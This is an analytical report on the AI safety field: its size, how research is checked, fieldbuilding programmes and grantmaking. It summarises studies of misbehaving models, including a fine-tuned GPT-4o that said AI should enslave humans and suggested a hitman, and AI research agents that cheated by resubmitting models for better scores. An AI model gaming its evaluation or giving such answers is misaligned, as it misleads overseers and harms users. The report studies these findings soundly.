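### Which comparisons survive

The field has grown under every definition that has figures for more than one year. McAleese's technical total doubled in three years, ETO's annual article count more than quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, and the conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026. How fast the field has grown is much less certain, and some of the growth may come from people adopting the label. Researchers choose their own tags on Google Scholar, where McAleese found 45 researchers with the "AI governance" tag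 in 2022 and over 300 in 2025.

Safety is also a small part of AI research on all of these measures, with shares ranging from less than 0.1% to about 8%. The share depends on the definition of safety and the total used for comparison, so any estimate should specify both.

The contrast between the United States and China looks fairly solid, at least for research in English. In ETO's latest figures, China produces more AI articles than the United States (459,932 against 261,681) but fewer safety articles (6,772 against 11,829). From these counts, safety makes up about 4.5% of American AI research and 1.5% of China's. A narrower definition could change both percentages, but it would reverse the order only if it affected the two countries very differently. Including articles published only in Chinese, which ETO can't count, could reverse the order more easily.

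Researchers also outnumber advocates in McAleese's tables, however the doubtful cases are classified. Adding Encode, a whistleblower-support group and a watchdog to the advocacy rows raises their total from 79 to 92, about a sixth of the 556 people in technical research. The ratio of technical to non-technical work depends more on which rows are counted. It is about 1.2 to 1 if every non-technical row is included, but more than 3 to 1 if only non-technical research and forecasting are.

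Comparing AI safety with other large projects requires the research-only figure. Replying to a reader who compared the field with climate work, McAleese suggested that a few thousand focused people can solve a major technical problem, citing the Human Genome Project's roughly 3,000 researchers. He got these figures from ChatGPT with web search, so they are rough. The comparable number for AI safety is 556, or perhaps 722, because the 1,100 also includes protest organisers and regulators.

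## How research findings are produced and checked

Counting papers gives a finding that others have reproduced the same weight as one that nobody has tested. The history of a single study shows better what checking involves.

### One study from question to use

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in fine-tuning, which means giving an existing AI model extra training. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to someone who was tired of their husband. About 20% of its answers to a set of test questions were misaligned,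 compared with none of the original model's. The researchers call this effect "emergent misalignment".

The project began when two of the researchers made an unexpected finding, and the team then looked for a cause. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* describes a survey in which experts failed to predict the result, so this research would have been hard to plan in advance. Models trained on secure code did not behave this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as the insecure code.

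Fieldbuilding, grantmaking and platform work all contributed to this paper. The team needed access to several models. OpenAI, which sells fine-tuning of its own models, gave the team computing credits. The researchers used an Alibaba model with public weights to follow the effect step by step during training. An Open Philanthropy grant supported two of them, another did the work as a MATS fellow, and Constellation hosted the team.

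The result first appeared in February 2025 as a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review. A large machine-learning conference published a version later that year. *Nature* received the manuscript in April 2025 and published it in January 2026.

*Nature*'s referees disagreed about the paper by Betley and colleagues, according to the published *Peer Review File*. One called the finding surprising and important and recommended acceptance. Another thought earlier work on how models refuse requests already explained much of the effect, and wanted tests in more domains and some defences. This referee also said the paper misused "emergent", a term from the science of complex systems, and still had "substantial reservations" after the revision, but the editors published the paper. Betley and colleagues kept the term, although it isn't in the *Nature* title. A co-reviewer also reported that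 the code runs.

Other researchers had meanwhile tried the experiment and produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports, in models from several companies. Some of this work shares authors with the original, so it isn't all independent. But it is probably better evidence of whether the effect is real than the referees' reports are, because referees mostly judge the evidence they are given.

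So far, the result seems to have mainly helped other researchers, some of whom have tested remedies. One team found that further training on a fairly small number of harmless examples notably reduced the misalignment. Betley and colleagues think companies should care because narrow fine-tuning is common in industry, but they don't name a company that has changed its practice. They also accept that their test questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in real use.

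### What counts as a result

In technical research, a result is usually a measured effect, with a comparison that rules out other explanations. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained language models from scratch on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding more documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. The team shared its models, data and tests, so anyone with enough computing power can look for mistakes.

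Conceptual research produces a definition, a distinction or an argument. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes "crisp" research tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, such as deciding what a paper implies. Experts can agree on whether an answer to a crisp task is right, but they may not agree when the task is fuzzy. The researchers argue that alignment involves many fuzzy tasks that people judge badly. A critic of an argument like this has to show that a premise is false or that the conclusion doesn't follow, because nobody can rerun it.

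Technical work can go wrong when researchers skip the conceptual part. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers about aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values. The papers rely heavily on preferences instead, such as which of two answers a person picks. A method can fit those choices accurately and still miss what people care about. The sample came from papers that cite four well-known works, so it leans towards one tradition.

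Governance research can produce a finding about how institutions behave or a design for a new rule. Silva's finding that most companies' safety frameworks don't require action on racial discrimination is fairly easy to check, because anyone can read the frameworks. A proposed rule is much harder to check, since the best evidence is what happens after someone adopts it.

### Where findings appear

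Conferences and journals send a paper to reviewers before they accept it. The reviewers are usually unpaid and have limited time, and they rarely repeat the experiments. A preprint gets no peer review, but other researchers can start testing it the day it is posted. This worked well for emergent misalignment, where follow-up studies came out before *Nature* accepted the paper. But that result was unusually striking, and other researchers may never test a less interesting preprint.

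On forums, people review research in the comments. Readers of McAleese's headcount, for example, convinced him that one of his early figures was too high. This review can be quick and well informed, but it depends on who reads the post.

Company reports are harder to assess because the company chooses what to publish and often has an interest in the result. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's AI agents did alignment research. The version on Anthropic's blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

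The claims also differ between versions. In its summary, Anthropic says the agents' best training recipe for one of its models was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production procedure. The preprint compares the recipe, which used about 2,400 training examples, with published recipes for other companies' and institutes' models, which used 100 to 1,000 times as much data. Outsiders can check the preprint's comparison much more easily than the summary's.

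### A proposed code of practice

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that safety research needs stricter standards than other AI research. Examples of success are enough to show that a model can do something, but showing that it will never do something catastrophic requires ruling out rare failures, possibly in a model that behaves well only during tests. A 99.9% success rate is excellent for most purposes, but the remaining 0.1% may include a catastrophic failure.

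Navaie, of Lancaster University, identifies five gaps between current practice and what safety requires. For each gap, he looked for a sign of good practice in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers.

| Gap | Sign of good practice | Papers showing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers aim at average performance | Reports worst-case or adversarial tests | 4 of 10 |
| Code and data come out late or not at all | Discloses enough for outside scrutiny | 1 of 10 |
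| Few people try to reproduce results | Cites an independent check of the main claim | 0 of 10 |
| Papers understate what is unknown | Discusses remaining risks or limitations | 9 of 10 |
| Criticism and failed results earn little credit | Reports results completely | 1 of 10 |

His code has eight rules for researchers:

- record hypotheses in advance, and release code and data
- report failures as well as successes, and disclose funding
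- make claims only as strong as the evidence
- have an independent team try to break any major safety claim
- keep datasets and models available in stable, documented versions
- make adversarial review the default
- keep a register of what remains uncertain
- label speculation clearly and look for bias

Navaie's scoring guide replaces the last rule with a different one, about explaining how people should use a result in decisions.

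The code's rules get stricter as the stakes rise. Researchers doing exploratory work have to do little more than label their guesses, but research that a company uses to justify releasing a model has to follow the whole code. Researchers can withhold dangerous details, but a named committee has to record why and set a date or condition for reconsidering. Navaie also suggests that funders reserve 5–10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. He thinks a company that was the only one to adopt the code would be at a disadvantage against faster competitors, so he wants conferences, funders and regulators to require it.

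There is no evidence yet that the code makes research more reliable. Navaie calls it a proposal and "not a validated intervention". He tried his scoring guide on eight influential papers, and a second person scored three of them with fairly similar results. That suggests people can apply the guide consistently, but it doesn't show that papers with higher scores are more often right. Navaie also writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers. This is wrong, because his own table gives averages of 0.75 to 1 out of 2 in three of the four groups. His broader point may still hold, since a score of 1 means strong internal checks without an outside one.

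The figure of zero out of ten is also weaker evidence of poor checking than it seems, because a new paper can hardly cite a replication of a result that nobody else has seen. The first preprint on emergent misalignment would probably have failed this test, even though other teams reproduced the effect within months. Following each paper for two or three years would better measure how often anyone checks the results.

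Navaie acknowledges that the code could also slow down research. Requiring researchers to record hypotheses in advance makes sense when they are testing a claim, but research on emergent misalignment began with an unexpected observation. The lighter rules for exploratory work would probably have allowed that research.

### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Independent checking doesn't help much if the test measures the wrong thing. In 2024, Ren and colleagues examined this problem in *Safetywashing*, a study led by the Center for AI Safety. They combined many language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. They chose the weights by principal component analysis, a statistical method that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The single score captured about three-quarters of that variation.

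They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. When no two models tie, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks and n is the number of models. A value of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means there is no relationship. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods, the correlation was about 0.8. A company could therefore safetywash just by building a more capable model and advertising its score. On tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous.

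When scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with general capability, a higher score is weak evidence that a particular safety method worked. The benchmark can still be useful. For example, a model may give fewer false answers because it knows more, and its users still benefit.

Later studies have partly avoided this problem by comparing versions of the same model. Betley and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, but on copies of one model that had been fine-tuned differently, so a difference in general capability is less likely to explain their results. Their main effect also gets worse as models improve, so waiting for better models would not fix it. Misaligned answers were nearly absent in weaker models, but made up about 20% of GPT-4o's answers and 50% of those from the newer GPT-4.1.

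Research that makes a model both safer and more capable is still hard to classify. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, can make a model less harmful, but it also turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Smart and colleagues quote a critic who says that companies' alignment work often becomes "product development in disguise". If customers would have paid for an improvement anyway, the safety researchers who produced it may have done little more than make it arrive sooner, and they may have helped speed up the development of more dangerous systems.

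Useful safety methods often have commercial benefits too. People want an assistant that follows instructions, admits uncertainty and doesn't invent facts, and companies are more likely to adopt a method that customers like. A rule that excluded everything with a commercial benefit would exclude much of the work most likely to reach real products. The Center for AI Safety's rule, which excludes projects that improve safety only by improving general capability, seems more sensible. It still requires estimating how much safety would have improved without the project, and people who disagree about that will classify the same paper differently.

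### AI agents as researchers

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do some of this research. They chose ten alignment failures that already had benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), social bias and privacy violations. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model on one graphics chip, and received a score. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again.

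The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.9 would have closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks by taking the geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve even one of them. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. This check wouldn't catch a method that raised safety scores by making the model more capable, although half an hour of training limits how much more capable the model can become.

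The best methods worked on all ten failures. They also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on larger models. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven.

Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so partly reflects luck. The scoring also penalized untested ideas heavily, because failing to improve on even one benchmark reduced the total to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Anthropic's headline figures for deception are that the agents closed 85% of the gap and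 the people closed 20%, but these compare the agents' best methods with the average human idea. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human idea at only 20%.

The agents also relied on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used a version of one published technique. Starting an agent with a human researcher's idea made no clear difference, but every agent had already read a survey of the human literature.

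A monitoring system confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. One safeguard, similar to a rule in Navaie's code, required each agent to write up its method before seeing the result, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards.

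Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect more trouble when there is no good benchmark. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents built from the same model may also share blind spots. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three share the same blind spot, it is still 10%. A company that wrongly assumed the errors were independent could release a dangerous model even if each study's 10% estimate was correct.

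*Alignment is not solved* is more optimistic about automation, because researchers can already measure progress in several areas of alignment, including monitoring and controlling untrustworthy models. In other areas, people could write a detailed marking scheme and keep improving it until it is hard to cheat. This could greatly extend what agents can do, but people would still have the difficult job of deciding whether the scheme captures what they care about.

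Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the best ones. The costs favour this arrangement. Running five agents for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each costs about $960, excluding model training, while one researcher working for eight hours at the study's rate costs $1,200. If the results hold up, safety research may need fewer people to think of variations on known training methods. It may need more people for work that the experiment doesn't show agents can do: finding new kinds of failure, building tests for them and judging whether the evidence is good enough to release a model.

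## How fieldbuilding and education bring people in

People who build tests for AI systems or judge safety evidence usually hear about the problem, take an introductory course, do research under a mentor for a few months and then look for a job. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, took most of these steps. Someone gave him Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015. He studied machine learning, got a grant in 2022 to do safety research on the side and joined the MATS fellowship in early 2023. He then founded Apollo, which he says "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, collected his account and several others in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026).

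### From first contact to a job

Students often first hear about AI safety from a book, a video or a university group such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team. These groups run discussions and retreats where students meet people who already work in the field. In a 2023 cost model, the Center for AI Safety estimated that an ambitious group at a top university would cost $350,000, apparently for one year. 80,000 Hours warns that groups easily fall apart without strong organisers.

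The usual next step is a course. BlueDot Impact trained 400 people in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. By late 2026, over 10,000 people had taken its free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. An early edition, run from Cambridge, cost £440 per student. Staff look for promising participants during the course and introduce them to employers and fellowship organisers, according to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*. They also make small grants to people who finish the course ready to build something.

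Some people then go to a bootcamp. ML4Good planned four nine-day camps in Britain and France for autumn 2026, each for about 20 people, and looked for applicants who had already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course.

Mentored fellowships are much harder to get into. MATS, which has offices in Berkeley and London, pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher, usually for 12 weeks. It received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers, according to an analysis of MATS's selection process. A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. For the track on machine-learning experiments, language models then marked the rest using this formula:

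score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS reduced the research mark by 40% for applicants whose experience was far from the projects they wanted to join. The top 600 or so could then apply to individual mentors, who ranked them. This is a sensible way to find people who can start quickly, but it probably favours those who would have entered the field without MATS.

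Each MATS fellow receives $1,250 a week plus $2,000 a week for computing, or $39,000 over 12 weeks, not counting housing, meals and staff. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports that 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021 and that 75% of alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Earlier, when advertising its summer 2026 programme, MATS put the share at about 80%, based on 446 fellows. The share may have fallen only because the newest fellows have had less time to find work.

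Policy fellowships work in a similar way, but comparable outcome figures are harder to find. GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, says in its annual report for 2025 that it accepted its largest cohort of year-long visitors so far. Its alumni went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and Britain's AI Security Institute, among other places, but a list of destinations doesn't show how often fellows get such jobs. Demand is high, since one round of a three-month policy fellowship at IAPS, a think tank, drew thousands of applications.

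Many fellows delay the last step, which is getting a job. MATS accepts over 80% of fellows for a further 6 to 12 months of funded research. Others do a second fellowship elsewhere. One researcher examined the profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships by hand and found that 139 had done at least one more fellowship.

### How many careers a course adds

A count of graduates in jobs overstates what a course achieved, because some of them would have got there anyway. The counterfactual impact, meaning the difference the course made, is roughly:

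careers added = graduates now in the field × share who would not have entered without the course

80,000 Hours applies this reasoning to BlueDot. At the time, BlueDot had reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom had full-time AI safety roles. 80,000 Hours supposes that the courses made each of those people around 10% more likely to join the field, which would mean that a team of seven added about 100 people to it.

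The 10% is an illustration that nobody has measured, and the result moves in direct proportion to it.

| Share who would not have entered without BlueDot | Careers added | Careers per employee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 50 | 7 |
| 10% | 100 | 14 |
| 30% | 300 | 43 |
| 50% | 500 | 71 |

The phrase "10% more likely" can also mean two things. If the course multiplied each graduate's chance of joining by 1.1, 909 of the 1,000 (1,000 ÷ 1.1) would have joined anyway and the course added 91. If it raised the chance by ten percentage points for all 7,000 people, it added 700. 80,000 Hours clearly means something close to the lower figure, since it calls 100 a reasonable approximation.

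The 1,000 is uncertain too, since it may include people who work on biosecurity. The organisers of the early Cambridge edition estimated that 18 of the 342 people they accepted, or 5%, had worked on AI safety before they started. If the share was the same among all 7,000, about 350 of the 1,000 were already in the field, and 10% of the remaining 650 is 65 careers. 80,000 Hours points out that some current students will take jobs later, while some graduates will leave the field.

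BlueDot has since grown to 20 staff and plans to have 50 within a year. If one in seven of its 10,000 trainees now works in the field, the same 10% gives about 143 careers, or 7 per employee instead of 14. The lower figure doesn't show that the new staff are less useful, because BlueDot now also makes grants and runs in-person programmes, and the results of both may take longer to appear.

A better estimate would compare people who took a course with similar people who didn't. MATS may already have the data for this, since it puts lower-ranked applicants on a waiting list and could check where they are working two years later. But in a September job advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), MATS says that it directs tens of millions of dollars a year towards safety research and that its view of its impact is "more qualitative than it should be". The new analyst will have to estimate what one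 extra fellow or mentor is worth.

### Measuring programmes in research years

The Center for AI Safety commissioned a more ambitious estimate in 2023. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). For each participant in a programme:

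QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

Scientist-equivalence is the value of an hour of someone's work relative to an hour of a research scientist's. A professor counts as 10, and an engineer or a PhD student as 0.1. The integral adds up research over the 60 years after the programme starts. The benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it, and cost-effectiveness is that benefit divided by the cost in millions of dollars.

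In a simple example, a $200,000 programme takes 10 undergraduates who will graduate in two years. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and without the programme none would do safety-relevant work. Ignoring discounts, each student's expected contribution is 0.02 × 58 years = 1.16 QARYs. Ten students contribute 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

The real calculations add the other factors. A companion analysis did the same for programmes aimed at people who already work in machine learning.

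| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| University group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize competition for professionals | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Conference workshop for professionals | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
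| Conference social for professionals | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| For comparison: one year's funding for a talented scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The modellers estimated that one scientist could do 84 research years in a year. They assumed the scientist was ten times as able as average and worked on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, then reduced the result slightly to account for time and productivity.

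The conference social cost $5,200, or about $15 per guest, which implies roughly 350 guests. Many were professors, each of whom counts as ten scientists in the model. If each guest shifts their research very slightly towards safety for many years, the party is worth more than a scientist's salary, but nobody checked whether they did. The modellers told a reader that their figures for changed research came from asking people with experience of the programmes what participants worked on before and after. They acknowledged that surveying the participants would be better. They also expected socials to scale much less well than workshops or prizes.

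The results are most sensitive to two assumptions. The first is the discount rate. The modellers valued research a year from now at 20% less than research today, because a new subfield tends to grow exponentially and early work influences later work. A third-year undergraduate might finish a PhD in about eight years, when a year of research would be worth 0.8⁸, or 17%, of a year of research now. The modellers also thought a 30% discount was plausible, which would reduce this to 6%. Someone who thinks the best safety work has to wait for more advanced models could reasonably use a negative discount rate. The rate has little effect on how most of the student programmes rank against each other, but it can determine whether students or professionals are the better investment.

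The second is relevance. The Center for AI Safety scored some research topics at zero and others at 100 times adversarial robustness. The modellers say that switching between two plausible sets of scores could change the final result a thousandfold. Sizeable changes to costs or to students' job prospects changed cost-effectiveness less than about threefold.

The modellers call the analysis a starting point for discussion and didn't want it to determine decisions. It seems most useful for showing which assumptions a disagreement depends on. It is much less useful as a ranking, particularly for fieldbuilding outside research, because QARYs assign no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or journalists.

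Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* evaluated another programme and estimated that each new researcher cost about $30,000. A commenter assumed that each one would do ten quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) of work, which gives 333 QARYs per million dollars. That is almost the same as the figure for undergraduate stipends, but it would be half as large if each researcher did five years instead of ten.

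### What people credit for their careers

In 2023 the capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. One open-ended question asked them to list the four most important influences on their careers. Bergal reports that 60% named a programme or organisation that her team was funding. 80,000 Hours puts the figure at "over 60%".

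| Influence | Share who listed it |
| --- | --- |
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| LessWrong | 4% |
| MATS | 2% |

This is decent evidence that organised efforts change careers, but the 60% is probably too high for the whole field. The team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the organisations whose influence it was studying. Respondents who knew that Coefficient Giving was asking may also have thought first of projects it funds. Bergal mentions both problems and says the team tries to correct for them.

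The survey also could not reach people who met a university group, disliked it and went into another field. Some people who credit a university group might have entered AI safety without it, perhaps by reading the same books a year later. The survey mostly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, when more people came to AI safety through effective altruism and MATS was new, so the low figure for MATS is weak evidence of the programme's influence now.

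MATS's own survey has a similar problem. In 2025, 123 alumni answered, and according to the analysis of the results, the survey attracted the engaged and successful ones. In the cohorts analysed, between 83% and 100% of respondents worked at an AI safety organisation, compared with the 75% that MATS gives for all alumni. When asked how MATS had helped, 32 people mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making fellows visible to employers. This may reduce the programme's counterfactual impact, because a stronger CV can help one applicant get a job that another would have done about as well.

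Chance also plays a part in how people enter the field. Adam Kaufman, who works at the research group Redwood, thinks he probably owes his job to a conversation with its chief executive in a hot tub at a student retreat. Funders can pay for more retreats, but they would struggle to predict which conversations will matter.

### More research fellows than places to put them

Kairos, which supports university groups, and Constellation estimate that around 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, compared with around 300 in everything else. By some counts, 2,000 is about as many people as work full time in the whole field. Some fellows will do more than one fellowship and others will go back to a degree, so fewer than 2,000 will be looking for research jobs at once. But even 1,000 would be a lot for the field to absorb in one year.

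Some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants. 80,000 Hours says that usually only a small fraction of them have what the employer wants, and those few tend to get several offers. Employers can therefore still struggle to fill posts, especially senior ones. Training more beginners adds applicants but does little to fill senior posts, at least for the first few years.

The other bottleneck is a shortage of experienced managers. The field has many people early in their careers, and researchers sometimes have to manage them because nobody else can. If an organisation with one good manager hires ten new researchers, they may get little supervision, and the manager may stop doing research.

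The shortage extends to the people who run the fellowships. While IAPS was receiving those thousands of applications for its policy fellowship, only a few qualified candidates applied for a job helping to run it. Kairos has a programme that trains students to build university groups, but most participants so far have gone into research instead.

### Objections to recruiting widely

*Two Buckets* criticises fieldbuilding from the inside, since its writer helps run the Cambridge AI Safety Hub. It argues that most programmes measure success by conference papers and career changes, and that neither is a good sign of impact. AI safety still has many easy questions that nobody has studied, so a newcomer can get a paper into a good conference within months. People then keep working on things they don't expect to matter, because quitting is hard. The writer also has the impression that the standard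 of recruits has fallen, but admits this could be wrong.

The essay proposes recruiting two kinds of people differently. A few have thought hard about how AI could go wrong and can set a direction for others. They need reading groups and time to write. Many more are excellent mathematicians or programmers who would otherwise join a trading firm, and they need computing power, a concrete project and a much shorter route into work. This division sounds practical, though the writer concedes that it is suspiciously convenient. A reader replied that strong technical people should also spend some time thinking about strategy. That seems right, since they may soon be choosing projects themselves.

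A more basic worry is that fieldbuilding supplies people to the companies that build dangerous systems. In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS found three alumni working on making AI more capable. Someone apparently from MATS later commented on Bergal's essay that alumni in safety roles outnumbered those in capabilities roles 8 to 1.

Another reader defended MATS with a hypothetical example. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 people to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers improves from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half the fellows went into capabilities work. This argument works if the ratio is what matters. If the main danger is how fast AI improves, the extra 500 capabilities researchers could still make things worse.

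The same readers also disagreed about whether fieldbuilding has done more harm than good so far. Earlier efforts to interest people in existential risk contributed, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and one reader thought that counting these companies would make fieldbuilding strongly harmful. Others replied that anyone who blames fieldbuilding for the companies should also credit it for the wider movement that worries about catastrophe. Without that movement, the world might face the same technology a little later and much less prepared. Nobody can observe that world, so people's answers depend heavily on how much they think the companies sped up AI development.

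Some readers also doubted that new recruits would be ready in time. One guessed that half the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. The experiment in which Anthropic's agents outperformed human researchers at devising training methods makes this worry more serious for technical work, though the worry applies less to policy and communication. A defender of fieldbuilding said that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved.

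Someone else objected that people with ten years' experience feeding the homeless seem to feel pressure to work on AI whatever their skills. Recruiters don't bear the loss when a good public-health worker leaves public health, and the figures for BlueDot and MATS don't include it. 80,000 Hours accepts that fieldbuilding can push people towards less useful work, or put off the most capable people, who have high standards and good alternatives. It thinks both are much rarer than the benefits, but says that people who never get involved are hard to survey.

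### The case for more fieldbuilders

Bergal thinks that capacity building, her term for fieldbuilding, is still badly short of people. She argues that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to work on AI risk for life has nearly doubled their lifetime contribution. The gain depends on how good their own work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of similar ability. She uses the survey and the career stories mainly to show that persuasion works.

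She thinks many of the people who narrowly get hired at organisations such as Apollo, Redwood, GovAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams could found a fieldbuilding organisation, or join one early, and would do more good there. In her experience, programmes and events can be useful without being exceptional, whereas most writing and video reaches few people. She would like to see retreats where students meet professionals, introductory workshops for policymakers and journalists, and programmes for mid-career professionals.

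Bergal says she has no rigorous way to compare fieldbuilding with direct work. She also has a professional interest in the answer, since her team gave away over $150 million in 2025 and needs good projects to fund. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, was more cautious when she put the claim to him. He didn't know how many of these people could run such an organisation, but thought those who could should strongly consider it. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed that the work is underrated and wanted researchers to spend more of their own time on it.

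Bergal and the critics of mass recruitment disagree less than they seem to, because the field can have too many junior researchers and too few founders, managers and operations staff. Her argument is strongest for fieldbuilding that produces people for those scarcer roles, and weaker for another introductory course whose graduates will mostly apply for the same research fellowships.

Pay and prestige may explain part of the shortage. The median technical role pays more than the median fieldbuilding role, and people find it easier to move from research into fieldbuilding than to move back. One reader suggested that a funder insure people it wants to see try fieldbuilding, by promising them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if they fail and can't find another decent job. The reader expected few people to need the money for long.

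Some programmes have started training people for these roles. MATS opened a track for founders and fieldbuilders in autumn 2026, and GovAI plans to adapt its programmes to support careers outside research and policy.

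## How grantmaking allocates money

MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and many university groups get money from the same eleven-person capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving. That team makes up a third of Coefficient's AI grantmaking staff, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Its choices therefore affect both who enters the field and what the field studies.

### From donor to project

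Most of Coefficient's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that the couple worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to build a separate organisation instead of hiring their own foundation staff. They wanted other donors to be able to use the organisation's research too.

A grantmaker first sets a scope. Coefficient, for example, has separate teams for AI governance, for fieldbuilding, and for projects that would matter most if very powerful AI arrives within a few years. Staff then look for projects by reading applications, renewing earlier grants, or identifying a gap and recruiting someone to fill it, according to a Coefficient employee's essay, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Coefficient has moved towards recruiting founders because many gaps, such as the lack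 of a credible scorecard for AI companies, attracted no good applications.

Next, a grantmaker investigates the project. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one other person, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The funder then pays, sometimes with conditions, such as requiring the grantee to raise matching donations.

Following up on grants is the last step and the one outsiders see least. Coefficient says it learns from watching its grants since 2015 and from private information about grantees. But one reader of the employee's essay thought Coefficient's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight and wanted a public account of what went wrong.

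### Three ways to choose

Programme staff can study a subject for years and help a grantee grow, but each can handle only a limited number of grants. A funder can instead delegate its budget to people outside the organisation. Manifund, a public funding platform, gives money to "regrantors" who make their own decisions, sometimes within days. It made 234 grants in 2025 totalling about $6 million, an average of roughly $26,000 each, compared with about $1.8 million for Coefficient's published AI grants that year. Delegation suits small, urgent projects, though which projects get funded depends heavily on whom the regrantors know.

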